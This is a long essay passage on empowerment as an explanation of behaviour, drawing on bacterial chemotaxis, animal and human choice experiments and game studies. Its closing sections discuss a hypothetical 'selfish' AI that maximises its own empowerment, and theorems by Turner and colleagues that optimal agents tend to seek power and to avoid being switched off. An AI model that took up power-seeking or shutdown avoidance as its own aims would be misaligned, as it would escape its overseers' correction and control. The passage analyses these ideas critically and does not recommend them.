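The best sensors had one of two shapes. Near the source, the points formed a cluster, which gave the agent its approximate position relative to the source. Further away, they formed an arc, which gave only the direction of the source. When Klyubin and colleagues tried every distance up to 20 cells for the 2008 paper, the best shape changed abruptly at about 12 cells. Arcs had already appeared in the population at shorter distances, but selection favoured the clusters, which gave more empowerment there.

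The second experiment fixed the sensor and varied the actions. The sensor had 16 possible readings for the approximate direction of the source, and the agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells along either axis. From the three starting points nearest the source, four different jumps were enough to reach the maximum of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. From the three furthest, the agent could not get round to the other side of the source in four jumps. It had 2.81 bits, and the algorithm reduced its repertoire to two or three jumps. Repeated runs produced many different sets of jumps that were equally good, whereas in the first experiment the sensors far from the source were almost the same each time. Klyubin and colleagues expect selection on real limbs to be stronger, because moving them uses energy.

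The algorithm was not programmed to replace clusters with arcs, so the result shows that empowerment can fit a sensor to its surroundings. But the algorithm selected for empowerment directly, whereas under the evolutionary hypothesis empowerment rises when nature selects for survival and offspring. To test this hypothesis, Salge and colleagues propose evolving simulated organisms for an objective other than empowerment and measuring whether their empowerment increases.

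The 2005 paper also describes a case in which empowerment and usefulness differ. Suppose an animal living in darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash even if the flash had no use, whereas selection for offspring would preserve them only if the flash helped the animal, for example to find food or a mate.

### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

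*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a good test case because biologists know in detail how it moves. It swims forward in "runs", interrupted by "tumbles" that turn it in a random direction. It can't steer towards food, but it can compare the concentration of an attractant now with that a moment ago, and it tends to run for longer when the concentration is rising. This moves it up the gradient on average, a behaviour called chemotaxis. For example, if a cell moving along a line has runs that last 1.1 seconds uphill and 0.9 seconds downhill, it spends 55 per cent of its running time going uphill, and so drifts upwards at a tenth of its swimming speed.

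In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the cells use to swim towards an attractant. They exposed hundreds of immobilised cells to small changes in attractant concentration and recorded the response of the enzymes attached to the receptors. They also tracked swimming cells in gradients of different steepness. A cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to detect before each tumble whether the concentration was rising. In shallow gradients, the cells received only about a hundredth of a bit per second.

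They used this information well, climbing at about 66 per cent of the highest speed it allows. In the steepest gradient tested, their average upward speed was about 1.7 micrometres per second, so a cell would take about ten minutes to climb one millimetre.

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated how much information the arriving attractant molecules carry about the gradient. In shallow gradients, the cells encode at least a hundred times less information than this, mostly because of noise in their own signalling. If adaptation maximised what an organism can sense, we would expect better sensors. Less noisy signalling may take more resources than the extra information is worth, but then adaptation is a trade-off between information and resources, which we would also expect if selection favours leaving more offspring.

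### Fuel and reachable places

A toy model makes the argument about sugar precise. A bacterium lives on a long line of positions and can step left, step right or stay. Each step uses one unit of fuel, the horizon is five steps, and the outcome is the bacterium's final position. With five units of fuel, it can reach 11 positions, including its starting one, which gives log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits of empowerment. With two units, it can reach only 5 positions, or 2.32 bits. More than five units doesn't increase empowerment, because the bacterium can't use the extra fuel within the horizon.

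Food can raise empowerment before the bacterium eats it. If there is plenty of food two cells to the right, a bacterium with two units of fuel can refuel there and travel three cells further. It can then reach 8 cells, so its empowerment is 3 bits. Food three cells away makes no difference, because the bacterium can't reach it.

In this model, sugar provides options only to a hungry bacterium with food in reach. A bacterium that already has five units gains nothing from more food, so it has no reason to approach it. Real *E. coli* behave differently. In *Chemotaxis as a navigation strategy to boost range expansion*, Cremer, Honda and colleagues (2019) found that well-fed populations in soft agar follow attractants into unoccupied territory long before their food runs out. Low concentrations of an attractant guide the population like an aroma, and it spreads faster and grows larger than it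 would without this guidance.

Empowerment can explain this if we choose a longer horizon, over which the food will run out and new territory will matter. Maximising the number of descendants can also explain it, without any horizon. Some responses don't fit either seeking food or keeping options open very well. According to AZoLifeSciences' *How Microbes Use Opposing Signals To Catch Moving Nutrients* (2026), *E. coli* can be repelled by compounds it could use as food, and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another bacterium, may even swim towards harmful substances.

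### What the bacterium can sense

The toy model counts positions, but Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment by what the agent senses, and *E. coli* cannot sense its position. It mainly senses whether the attractant around it is increasing or decreasing, so its empowerment by the 2005 definition depends on how much its runs and tumbles could affect this signal.

The hundredth of a bit per second measures the influence of the signal on the cell's behaviour. Empowerment concerns the influence of behaviour on the signal, so this figure doesn't answer the question. Mattingly and colleagues point out that behaviour influences the signal even in a cell that ignores the attractant, because swimming through a gradient changes the concentration around the cell.

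Their measurements do suggest what a cell would do if it sought this kind of control. At the concentrations they used, *E. coli* responds to relative changes, so an increase from 100 to 110 units has about the same effect as one from 200 to 220. If the concentration rises by the same amount with every micrometre, a run of a given length causes a smaller relative change the further up the gradient the cell is. Where the concentration is twice as high, the effect on the receptors is half as large, and the information they receive about it falls to about a quarter.

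A cell that preferred places where its movements changed this signal most would therefore swim down such a gradient, but *E. coli* swims up. This counts against the hypothesis if the horizon is short and the cell senses only the attractant. The prediction could change if the horizon were long enough to include starvation, or if the cell also sensed its internal energy. The example of the bacterium and its sugar thus depends on assumptions about sensors and horizon that Klyubin and colleagues never stated.

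### The cost of being able to swim

If organisms acted to maximise their options, one might expect bacteria to keep the ability to swim whenever possible. This ability takes a lot of resources. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, a review, reports that building the swimming apparatus takes up to several per cent of the protein in an *E. coli* cell, and running it takes a similar share of the cell's energy.

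Ni, Colin and colleagues (2019), in *Growth-rate dependent resource investment in bacterial motile behavior quantitatively follows potential benefit*, found that cells invest more in swimming when they grow slowly on poor food. According to the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020), they do this even when there is no gradient to follow, so they may be preparing for gradients that appear later. This is the closest evidence in bacteria to the preparedness that empowerment is supposed to measure. However, the investment rises in proportion to how much chemotaxis could help a cell find food and grow, so the result can be explained without assuming that cells value the places they can reach for their own sake.

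*Physics of swimming and its fitness cost determine strategies of bacterial investment* tested directly whether *E. coli* maximises its ability to swim. In a rich medium, the laboratory strains did so, up to a physical limit beyond which investing more in swimming would have been wasted. When food was limited, they stopped short of the maximum, at about the point where the benefit of finding additional nutrients levels off. An earlier study of a different laboratory strain reached another conclusion, so these results may not hold for all *E. coli*.

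Losing the ability to swim can even be an advantage. According to *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs*, mutants without flagella, the rotating filaments that propel the cell, grow considerably faster than their parent strain in laboratory medium, especially on poor food. Selection for empowerment with a penalty for resource use would also remove the flagella, even though the mutants appear to have fewer options. In a well-stirred flask, swimming takes a cell nowhere in particular and hardly changes what it senses, so flagella contribute little to its empowerment there.

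Experiments on how bacteria colonise new ground distinguish more clearly between having more options and having more offspring. In *An evolutionary stable strategy to colonize spatially extended habitats*, Liu, Cremer and colleagues (2019) studied which traits make *E. coli* successful colonisers by selecting the strains that did best at a certain distance from the starting point. According to UC San Diego, the best speed of expansion increased in proportion to that distance, so slower strains did best nearby. All else being equal, a faster strain can reach more places in the same time, so a count of reachable places would always favour it, but selection favoured it only when the ground to be colonised was far away.

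### Rank among chimpanzees

Rank is harder to model than sugar because its value depends on what other chimpanzees do. Some invented numbers show how channel capacity would express the claim that rank gives a male more choice of mates. A low-ranking male with access to one female can either mate with her or not, which gives him one bit. If a higher-ranking male interrupts half of his attempts, the low-ranking male has only 0.32 bits, because a failed attempt has the same outcome as no attempt. A high-ranking male who can mate with any one of four females, or with none, has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

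High rank can also reduce a male's options. Suppose the high-ranking male must fight to keep his position and has a 30 per cent chance, whatever he chooses to do, of an injury that leaves him unable to do anything. His empowerment falls to 0.7 × 2.32 = 1.63 bits, barely more than the 1.58 bits of a lower-ranking male with three safe options. If the risk is 40 per cent, he has 1.39 bits and would be better off with the lower rank. Time spent defending his position also reduces his options, since he can't visit a distant fruit tree while guarding a mate.

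Whether rank increases a chimpanzee's empowerment depends on which outcomes count. The dominant male probably has more empowerment if only matings count, but a male who doesn't compete for rank might have more if feeding places and companions count too.

Even a close correlation between rank and number of offspring would not show that chimpanzees seek options. Evolution could have given them a desire for status because high-ranking ancestors had more descendants, and males would then compete for rank just as the empowerment hypothesis predicts. A useful comparison would have to separate choice from reproduction. Suppose one male can mate once with any of four females, each with a 5 per cent chance of conceiving, while another has access to only one female, with a 50 per cent chance. If not mating also counts as an option, the first male has 2.32 bits of empowerment and the second has one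 bit, but the second can expect ten times as many offspring.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative to the hypothesis is that evolution gave each species separate drives for things that helped its ancestors reproduce, such as sugar or status. A single measure of options would be simpler than several drives, but if each drive covered many situations, evolution still wouldn't have to shape every behaviour separately. Separate drives can also explain why a bacterium responds to an attractant that is not good food, as long as following it used to lead to more offspring.

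Homeostasis can be even simpler. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* describes simulated bacteria whose tumbling depends on a product of their own metabolism. In a rich area, they make so much of it that they tumble almost constantly and hardly move. In a poor area, they wander at random until they find somewhere better. The bacteria gather around the food without comparing places or counting options. They have the most fuel for travelling there, so an observer who looked only at their final positions might conclude that they were maximising their empowerment.

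Learning from rewards could also explain the behaviour of an animal with a brain. A chimpanzee may seek rank because rank has brought it food and matings before. If so, an option that has never led to a reward should have little value to the animal. Under the empowerment hypothesis, an animal values even options it has never used, provided it knows about them.

Some animals have to find the source of a scent that reaches them only in scattered whiffs, with no smooth gradient to follow. In 2007, Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed a strategy called infotaxis, in which the animal moves wherever it expects to learn most about the source's location. An animal seeking empowerment might also approach the scent, but for a different reason. Once the animal knows where the source is, infotaxis gives it no further guidance, while empowerment can still favour one place over another.

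The most ambitious rival explanation is active inference, a free-energy theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It holds that an organism perceives and acts so as to minimise a single quantity, variational free energy, which is roughly a measure of how improbable the organism's observations are under its own model of the world. The organism chooses between actions by comparing their expected free energy. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) showed that one can replace expected free energy with empowerment or another intrinsic motivation and keep most of the rest of the theory. Evidence that a brain makes inferences in the way active inference describes would therefore not show which of these motivations it has.

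### Telling the explanations apart

Food and options usually go together, so a good test has to make them conflict. Suppose the bacterium in the toy model can choose between the closed end of a long passage, which has more food than it can use, and an open stretch without food. At the closed end, it can reach 6 cells in five steps (2.58 bits). In the open stretch, the number of cells it can reach depends on its remaining fuel. With three units, it can reach 7 cells (2.81 bits), so an empowerment-seeking bacterium chooses the open stretch. With two units, it can reach only 5, so it chooses the closed end. A bacterium that seeks only food chooses the closed end in both cases.

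A longer horizon can remove this difference. Over 20 steps, a bacterium at the closed end can reach 21 cells, which gives it 4.39 bits of empowerment, while one in the open stretch with five units of fuel can still reach only 11. Empowerment then favours the food too. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues discuss the similar case of a predator chasing its prey. The chase takes time and energy, which lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and raises its empowerment in the long term. They conclude that, with a long enough horizon, the principle covers the pursuit of specific targets.

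That makes the principle more general, but also easier to fit to any behaviour after the fact. A researcher who has observed the predator can choose a long horizon if it chased its prey and a short one if it didn't. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would have to fix the horizon, the actions and the outcomes that count before observing the animal, and then predict a choice that the rival explanations don't predict. This is easier in a laboratory, where an experimenter can offer an animal more choice without offering it more food.

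## Experiments on choice and control in animals, children and adults

An experimenter can offer an animal more choice without more food by running each trial in two stages. In the first stage, the animal selects either a free option, which lets it choose between several actions in the second stage, or a forced option, which allows only one. If both options bring the same reward, a preference for the free option suggests that the animal values the choice itself.

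### Free and forced choice

Rats, pigeons and monkeys working for food or drink all prefer an option that lets them choose again over one that doesn't, as Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues recount in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023). This preference fits a drive for control, but it can have other causes.

In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, Smith, Bailey and colleagues (2016) offered pigeons two options that gave food equally often. One led half the time to a signal that food was certain, and otherwise to a dark period without food. The other always led to a signal that meant food half the time. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, even when the signal for certain food appeared only 12.5 per cent of the time and the option gave a quarter as much food as the other. Neither option let a pigeon influence which signal appeared, so a drive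 for control doesn't explain the preference. In experiments that compare free with forced choice, the free-choice option may also come with different signals, such as two lit keys instead of one, and a pigeon might prefer those signals rather than the choice.

Munuera and colleagues ran the two-stage experiment with 58 people who could win money by selecting abstract images. The free option let them pick one of two images, while under the forced option the computer picked the image. In every block of trials, the better of the two free images paid as often as the forced one, and the participants practised until they knew the odds. They took the free option in 64 per cent of the test trials.

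Curiosity is an unlikely explanation, because the preference did not fade within a block, even when there was nothing left to learn. Another possible explanation is a learning error. Suppose both free images pay half the time, but someone's experience suggests 60 per cent for one and 40 per cent for the other. If this person judges the free option by its better image, the option seems to pay 60 per cent of the time. The error should disappear when one image always pays and the other never does. In that block, people still took the free option 66 per cent of the time, although they won slightly less often with it because they sometimes picked the wrong image.

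Whether this supports empowerment depends on which outcome we count. If we count winning or not winning, the free option gives one bit of empowerment when one image always pays and the other never does, and zero bits when both pay half the time, because the choice then doesn't affect the odds. The forced option always gives zero bits. A drive for control over the money should therefore produce a strong preference for the free option in the first case and none in the second, but people took it 66 and 65 per cent of the time. If we count which image gets selected, the free option gives one bit in every block, which fits the steady preference. A general liking for making one's own decisions fits it equally well.

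In a second experiment, Munuera and colleagues measured how much chance of a reward 36 other people would give up to be able to choose. The better free image always gave a reward 75 per cent of the time. When the forced image did too, people took the free option in 68 per cent of trials. This fell to 49 per cent when the forced image gave a reward 85 per cent of the time, and to 39 per cent when it did so 95 per cent of the time. By interpolation, the average person was indifferent at 88 per cent, and so would give up about 13 percentage points of their chance of a reward to choose. Even at 95 per cent, 32 of the 36 sometimes took the free option. People estimated the odds about equally well for free and forced images, so misjudged odds don't explain the preference.

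This is some of the best evidence that people value choice beyond what it earns them, but it is weaker evidence that they value options they don't use. The computer models could reproduce how individuals behaved at different levels of risk only if they included a tendency to overvalue rewards obtained by choosing. Someone who values a euro more when they got it by choosing will prefer the option that lets them choose, even if they don't care how many outcomes are open to them.

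A third experiment weakened the link between people's actions and the resulting images. This made people less inclined to seek a choice after a forced trial, as expected if they have a drive for control, but they remained very willing to take the free option again after a free trial. In the uncontrollable trials, they tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to compensate for lost control, but it could also be habit.

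Choosing is usually useful outside such tasks as well. *Choice versus no choice*, a review of applied research, covers 22 experiments that measured whether participants preferred to choose, and 16 used likely rewards as the options. A child who can choose between two snacks gets the one they feel like eating, so they could prefer to choose even without a drive for control.

### Controllable and uncontrollable shocks

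Research on learned helplessness compares animals that can control something unpleasant with animals that can't. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them, by pressing a panel. Later, both dogs could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks usually escaped, while most of the others gave up. Since the earlier shocks were the same for both dogs, the difference must have come from whether they could control them.

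Seligman and Maier originally concluded that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016, they reversed this explanation because of later work, much of it on rats. They now think that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged shocks, and that animals can learn that they have control. A region in the front of the brain detects this control and suppresses the brainstem activity that would otherwise make the animal passive.

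An animal that computed its empowerment would need some way to detect control, so this finding fits the strong form of the behavioural empowerment hypothesis. But a brain can detect control without seeking it for its own sake. The dogs could not choose between controllable and uncontrollable shocks, and even if they could, they might have chosen control just to end the shocks. A better test would let an animal choose between two situations with identical shocks, only one of which also let it control something harmless, such as a light.

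### Infants and moving mobiles

Experiments with infants avoid this problem because moving a mobile brings neither food nor relief from pain. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, by Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, describes several such experiments. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to an infant's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Infants as young as three months learned to move the mobile this way. In similar experiments, infants set off a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads on a pressure-sensitive pillow. They kept doing this even when they no longer watched the result, except for a brief glance to check that it had worked.

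The infants also smiled and cooed when their movements reliably had an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. This is good evidence that infants enjoy control, because they saw the same thing in both cases. It doesn't show that they would choose a situation with more possible outcomes over one with fewer.

In a more recent experiment by Sloan and colleagues (2023), infants alternated between kicking and lying still. Yiu and colleagues regard this as a way of increasing empowerment, since an infant that only wanted to see the mobile move would keep kicking. However, alternating raises only effective empowerment, the influence the infant is using. Its potential empowerment is one bit as long as kicking and lying still would have different results. An infant that wanted to find out whether it was causing the movement would alternate too, so the behaviour also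 fits a drive for information.

### Machines that make stars

Researchers can ask older children and adults directly which of several devices they prefer. Yiu and colleagues showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another, each with a large, a medium and a small slot. On the first machine, every slot produced a star of the same size. On the second, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The third produced stars of random sizes from every slot.

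The second machine gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment, and the other two give zero. Yiu and colleagues describe the first machine as controllable because its result is predictable, but choosing a different slot doesn't change that result. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore prefer the second machine and be indifferent between the other two.

Yiu and colleagues then added an extra-small slot to each machine and first asked the participants to make things that they had not seen the machines produce. Forty-six per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults used the new slot on the second machine to make an extra-small star. The participants also mostly chose suitable slots to make hats of different sizes. These results show that the participants understood which machine gave them control, but not that any of them valued control for its own sake, because every task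 had a target.

The participants then said which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, and which they would keep for play. For work, 49 per cent of the children chose the second machine and 20 per cent chose the random one. Among the adults, 75 per cent chose the second machine. The paper prints 66.7 per cent for adults choosing the random machine, which is impossible because the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, but its test statistic corresponds to 6.67 per cent.

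| Machine chosen | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot determines size | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |

The hypothesis concerns organisms without a specific goal, so the answers about play bear on it more directly. Adults still preferred the second machine, which supports a drive for control, but children chose the three machines about equally often. Both groups were more likely to choose the random machine for play than for work. Curiosity could explain this shift, since nine stars were hardly enough to establish that a machine was random. Novelty could also explain it, and some children may have answered carelessly.

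In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used two machines. On one, the slot determined the size of the star and its brightness was random. On the other, the slot determined brightness and size was random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 per cent of the children and 80 per cent of the adults chose the one that controlled size. To make brighter things, 71 per cent of the children and 88 per cent of the adults chose the one that controlled brightness. Both machines offer the same number of controllable outcomes, so empowerment alone gives no reason to prefer either.

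### Exploration in Little Alchemy 2

Games let researchers observe many more decisions than questionnaires do. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed almost 4.7 million moves by 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to look for new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements, but only about one combination in 75 works. Players keep every element they make and are not paid to play.

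Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements a player can make by combining it with any other. By this measure, "human" scores 83 and "alien" scores 1. Players don't know these numbers, so the main analysis used neural networks to estimate how likely each combination was to work and what it would produce. The networks learned from word meanings and from parts of the game's table of combinations.

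For each combination a player tried, Brändle and colleagues drew a random alternative the player could have tried, and measured how well different scores distinguished the two. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38, and a preference for rarely used elements, a measure of uncertainty, had a coefficient of 0.22. The model with both described players better than either alone. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used. When this tendency was added to the model, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40.

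Much of this effect could come from players trying combinations they expect to work, because a combination that fails cannot lead to anything. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. This analysis used the game's true table, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with 0.38. Another analysis controlled for the estimated chance of success and gave 0.12. Players therefore seem to have a modest preference for versatile elements even when the analysis accounts for success.

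Players were also more likely to continue after making versatile elements, with a coefficient of 0.41, compared with −0.31 for successful combinations in general. Perhaps a player who has just made "human" sees more left to try than one who has just made "alien", and so is less inclined to stop.

Brändle and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simplified game, Tiny Alchemy, and a version called Tiny Pixels, in which the elements had scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The 97 players of Tiny Alchemy again favoured versatile elements, with a coefficient of 0.30. Among the 98 players of Tiny Pixels, who couldn't tell which elements would be versatile, the coefficient was −0.05. We would expect this difference if people seek empowerment, or if they seek any other benefit that depends on knowing what an element is.

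In both versions, players earned ten cents for every new element, so a player who cared only about money would have a reason to make versatile elements. The original game has no payment, but someone who enjoys each discovery would similarly value "human" because it can lead to up to 83 more. Brändle and colleagues also point out that players may set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell, but they did not test this explanation.

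### Counting combinations instead of bits

The number of combinations is a stand-in for empowerment and can rank the same choices differently. If the outcome is the player's collection of elements, one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different collections the player could have after the next move. A player who can make 20 new elements has log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits, because a failed combination, which leaves the collection unchanged, is one more possible outcome. An element that makes 10 further discoveries possible raises this to 4.95 bits. For a player who can already make 200 new elements, the same element raises empowerment only from 7.65 to 7.72 bits. The element's score based on the number of combinations is the same for both players.

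The stand-in also counts combinations with elements that the player doesn't have yet, so "Human" scores 83 even for a player who can currently use it in only three ways.

True empowerment reverses the ranking when the horizon is very long. Players can't get rid of an element once they have made it, so making one rules out every future collection without it. A player with time to make everything therefore has the most possible futures before making anything, and a player who already has all 720 elements has zero empowerment. An agent that maximised empowerment over such a horizon would repeat combinations that fail. The preference for versatile elements is therefore evidence for empowerment only if the horizon is short or the stand-in is used.

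Letting players use each element only once would distinguish the enjoyment of discovery from a preference for options. "Human" could then lead to any one of 83 elements and "alien" to only one, so each would bring one discovery. A player who cared only about the number of discoveries would be indifferent between them, while one who valued options would still choose "human". The possible results would have to be equally attractive, since otherwise a player could also choose "human" to get the best of them.

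### Comparing artificial players with people

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared several measures of intrinsic motivation with human play in three Atari games and a Minecraft task. They recorded up to seven artificial agents in each game and measured how much the images these agents saw overlapped with those human players saw. They then checked which measures were high for the agents with the most overlap, but did not calculate what motivated the people.

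Across 26 combinations of agent and game, the correlations with human similarity were as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|
| Input entropy (variety of images seen) | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.79 |
| Task reward | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 |

This ranking is only weak evidence against empowerment as the best single description of human play. The comparison favors the entropy measure, because it and human similarity both depend on which images an agent has seen. It also puts empowerment at a disadvantage, because Matusch and colleagues calculated only the agents' effective empowerment over the next image, which can be high for an agent that acts at random. In Breakout, where almost every action moves the paddle, the random agent had the highest empowerment score.

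The correlations also include an agent that did nothing in each game and scored at or near the bottom on every measure. In the submarine game Seaquest, the positive correlation between empowerment and human similarity depends entirely on this agent. The correlation is about 0.44 with the agent included and about −0.7 without it, calculated from the published values for the other six. The correlation between input entropy and human similarity stays positive without it, at about 0.6. Of the six, the agent trained on the game's score had the most empowerment and the least similarity to people, though six agents are too few for a firm conclusion.

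### Measuring channel capacity in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, came closer to the 2005 definition. They let 26 children aged eight to twelve and 24 adults play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without a goal or a visible score. None of the players had seen the game before. The researchers used each player's recorded moves to estimate how likely each action was to lead to each next state, then calculated one-step channel capacity from these estimates with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

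Lidayan and colleagues had to decide which parts of the game counted, as in the experiments by Ji and colleagues. They defined a state by what the player was facing, what the player carried, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out movement to focus on attempts to change the world, and they acknowledge that the results are sensitive to these choices.

Adults with more empowerment, more varied states and more information gain also unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Children's overall achievements were associated with empowerment and variety, but not with information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, which counts as information gain but doesn't unlock anything. If so, children may still have been looking for information, but less successfully than adults.

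Adults also had more empowerment than any of the trained artificial agents. None of those agents sought empowerment, because Lidayan and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding. The comparison therefore can't show whether an agent that seeks empowerment would play more like a person.

The empowerment score was the sum of the channel capacities of all the states a player had visited. If every state allows two distinct results, a player who has tried both actions in 100 states scores 100 bits and one who has done so in ten states scores 10 bits, although both had the same control at every moment. The score therefore rises with exploration of any kind. It also overlaps with the achievements, because making a tool changes what the player carries and so creates a new state. The correlations fit a drive for control, but curiosity would produce them too.

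One could test for the drive itself by checking whether a player who had a choice between states went to the one with the higher channel capacity. The calculation would have to use only what the player knew at that moment. Lidayan and colleagues combined the transitions from a player's whole session, so their estimate for an early state may reflect effects that the player discovered only later.

The players' self-talk suggests another explanation. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often expressed a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", had more achievements per game (correlation 0.80). The sample is tiny, and more capable players may talk about goals more. But a child who is trying to mine something already has a specific goal, so the behavioural empowerment hypothesis does not predict what that child will do next.

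## An agent whose only goal is its own empowerment

A designer can give an AI the goal of empowerment whether or not evolution gave animals a similar one. Salge and colleagues' modest case for doing so, called the AI empowerment hypothesis, is that seeking empowerment prepares an idle agent for many later tasks. Cannell's selfish AI rests on the stronger claim that nearly every goal requires the same means in the long run.

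Cannell presents this agent as the counterpart of the altruistic AI he favours, and doesn't recommend building it. He calls it the dangerous kind of AI that is indifferent to people. Both designs assume that empowerment can stand in for a long-term goal.

### Options in place of a distant goal

Natural selection favours offspring, and Cannell assumes that a person reproduces about 32 years after birth. The brain's fastest synchronised rhythms run at about 100 cycles per second, so a newborn would have to plan some 100 billion cycles ahead to work out which behaviour leads to the most descendants. Brains can't plan that far ahead, but they can tell whether they are gaining or losing health, knowledge, allies and wealth, which help with almost any goal that is far enough in the future.

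This is an application of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an early version for AI in 2008. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means make success more likely for a wide range of goals.

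Cannell derives much of human motivation from empowerment, including curiosity, the desire for status and most of what people call fun. He regards sex, and the love and empathy connected with it, as the main exceptions. However, evolution could have made people want status or fun for their own sake, just as it could have made chimpanzees want rank for its own sake.

The argument also applies only while the agent can't yet plan how to reach its goal. A chess player who can't see a forced win has good reason to prefer a position with many good moves. Once she sees a checkmate in two moves, the number of other moves no longer matters. The argument therefore supports seeking options as a temporary substitute for another goal, but not as a final goal.

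### How the selfish agent would choose

Cannell's selfish agent begins with a poor model of the world, and acts at random or imitates human data. As it learns, it becomes able to predict where its plans may lead. It then chooses a plan in four steps:

1. It predicts a range of possible futures for each plan.
2. In each future, it locates the part of the world that represents itself, as distinct from other agents.
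3. It estimates the empowerment that this future self would have.
4. It carries out the plan with the highest expected score.

Suppose a robot can spend the day charging its battery or exploring a cellar. If it charges, it will be able to reach 64 outcomes tomorrow, which is 6 bits of empowerment. The cellar contains a key that would let it reach 256 outcomes, or 8 bits, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the robot will get stuck there with no options, which is 0 bits. Exploring the cellar therefore has an expected empowerment of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 bits, so the robot charges its battery.

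The robot can calculate this only if it already knows about the key and the risk. Cannell therefore treats curiosity as a means to empowerment, since an agent that predicts the world better can usually control it better. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, reports that an agent that only minimises free energy comes to believe it has more control as it explores, even though it doesn't seek control. The paper concludes that designers need not add empowerment as a separate objective.

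Cannell suggests that as an agent becomes more patient, with its discount factor approaching 1, the best plan for empowerment and the best plan for its true utility become the same. He acknowledges that this fails for some utility functions, such as that of an agent that wants to die, but expects it to hold for most reasonable ones. He presents the claim as a consequence of instrumental convergence and does not prove it.

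### What Turner and colleagues proved about power

The best-known theorems on instrumental convergence come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do, on average, if its reward function were chosen at random. For a state s and a discount factor γ, their measure is

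POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the present state, V*(s) is the total discounted reward the best policy can earn from there, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent receives for being in that state. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

The main theorems compare sets of options. Suppose a patient agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent would stay forever. The right path leads to a junction where it can choose between two end states. Any three different rewards, such as 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the three end states in six ways. Going left is best in the two that put the 5 on the left, and going right is best in the other four. If the junction led to 1,000 end states, going left would be best for only one assignment in 1,001.

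Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then for any reward function, the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of that function as the second is. This theorem holds only under strict conditions on the environment. A second theorem applies more widely, but only to agents that care about their average reward in the very long run. Such agents tend to end up where they have more long-term possibilities.

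Most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid being switched off, because shutdown is a single state it cannot leave, while staying on usually keeps many others reachable. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, a game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If the rules stay the same but another reward function replaces the score, it is still optimal in most cases to avoid the ghosts, because a caught player can only remain in the "game over" state.

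These results don't depend on the agent having a human-like desire for power, an idea some critics see as a projection onto machines. They concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, whereas real systems learn imperfect policies and observe only part of the world. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Bits compared with average reward

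POWER and empowerment are easy to compare when an agent can choose freely among k end states. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest reward averages k/(k+1). For a patient agent, this is also the POWER of its present state. The empowerment of that state is log₂ k.

| End states | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
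| 8 | 0.89 | 3 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

Empowerment and POWER both rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off. An agent that can pick the best of eight end states already does well on average, so another thousand add little to its POWER. Empowerment rises by one bit each time the number of end states doubles.

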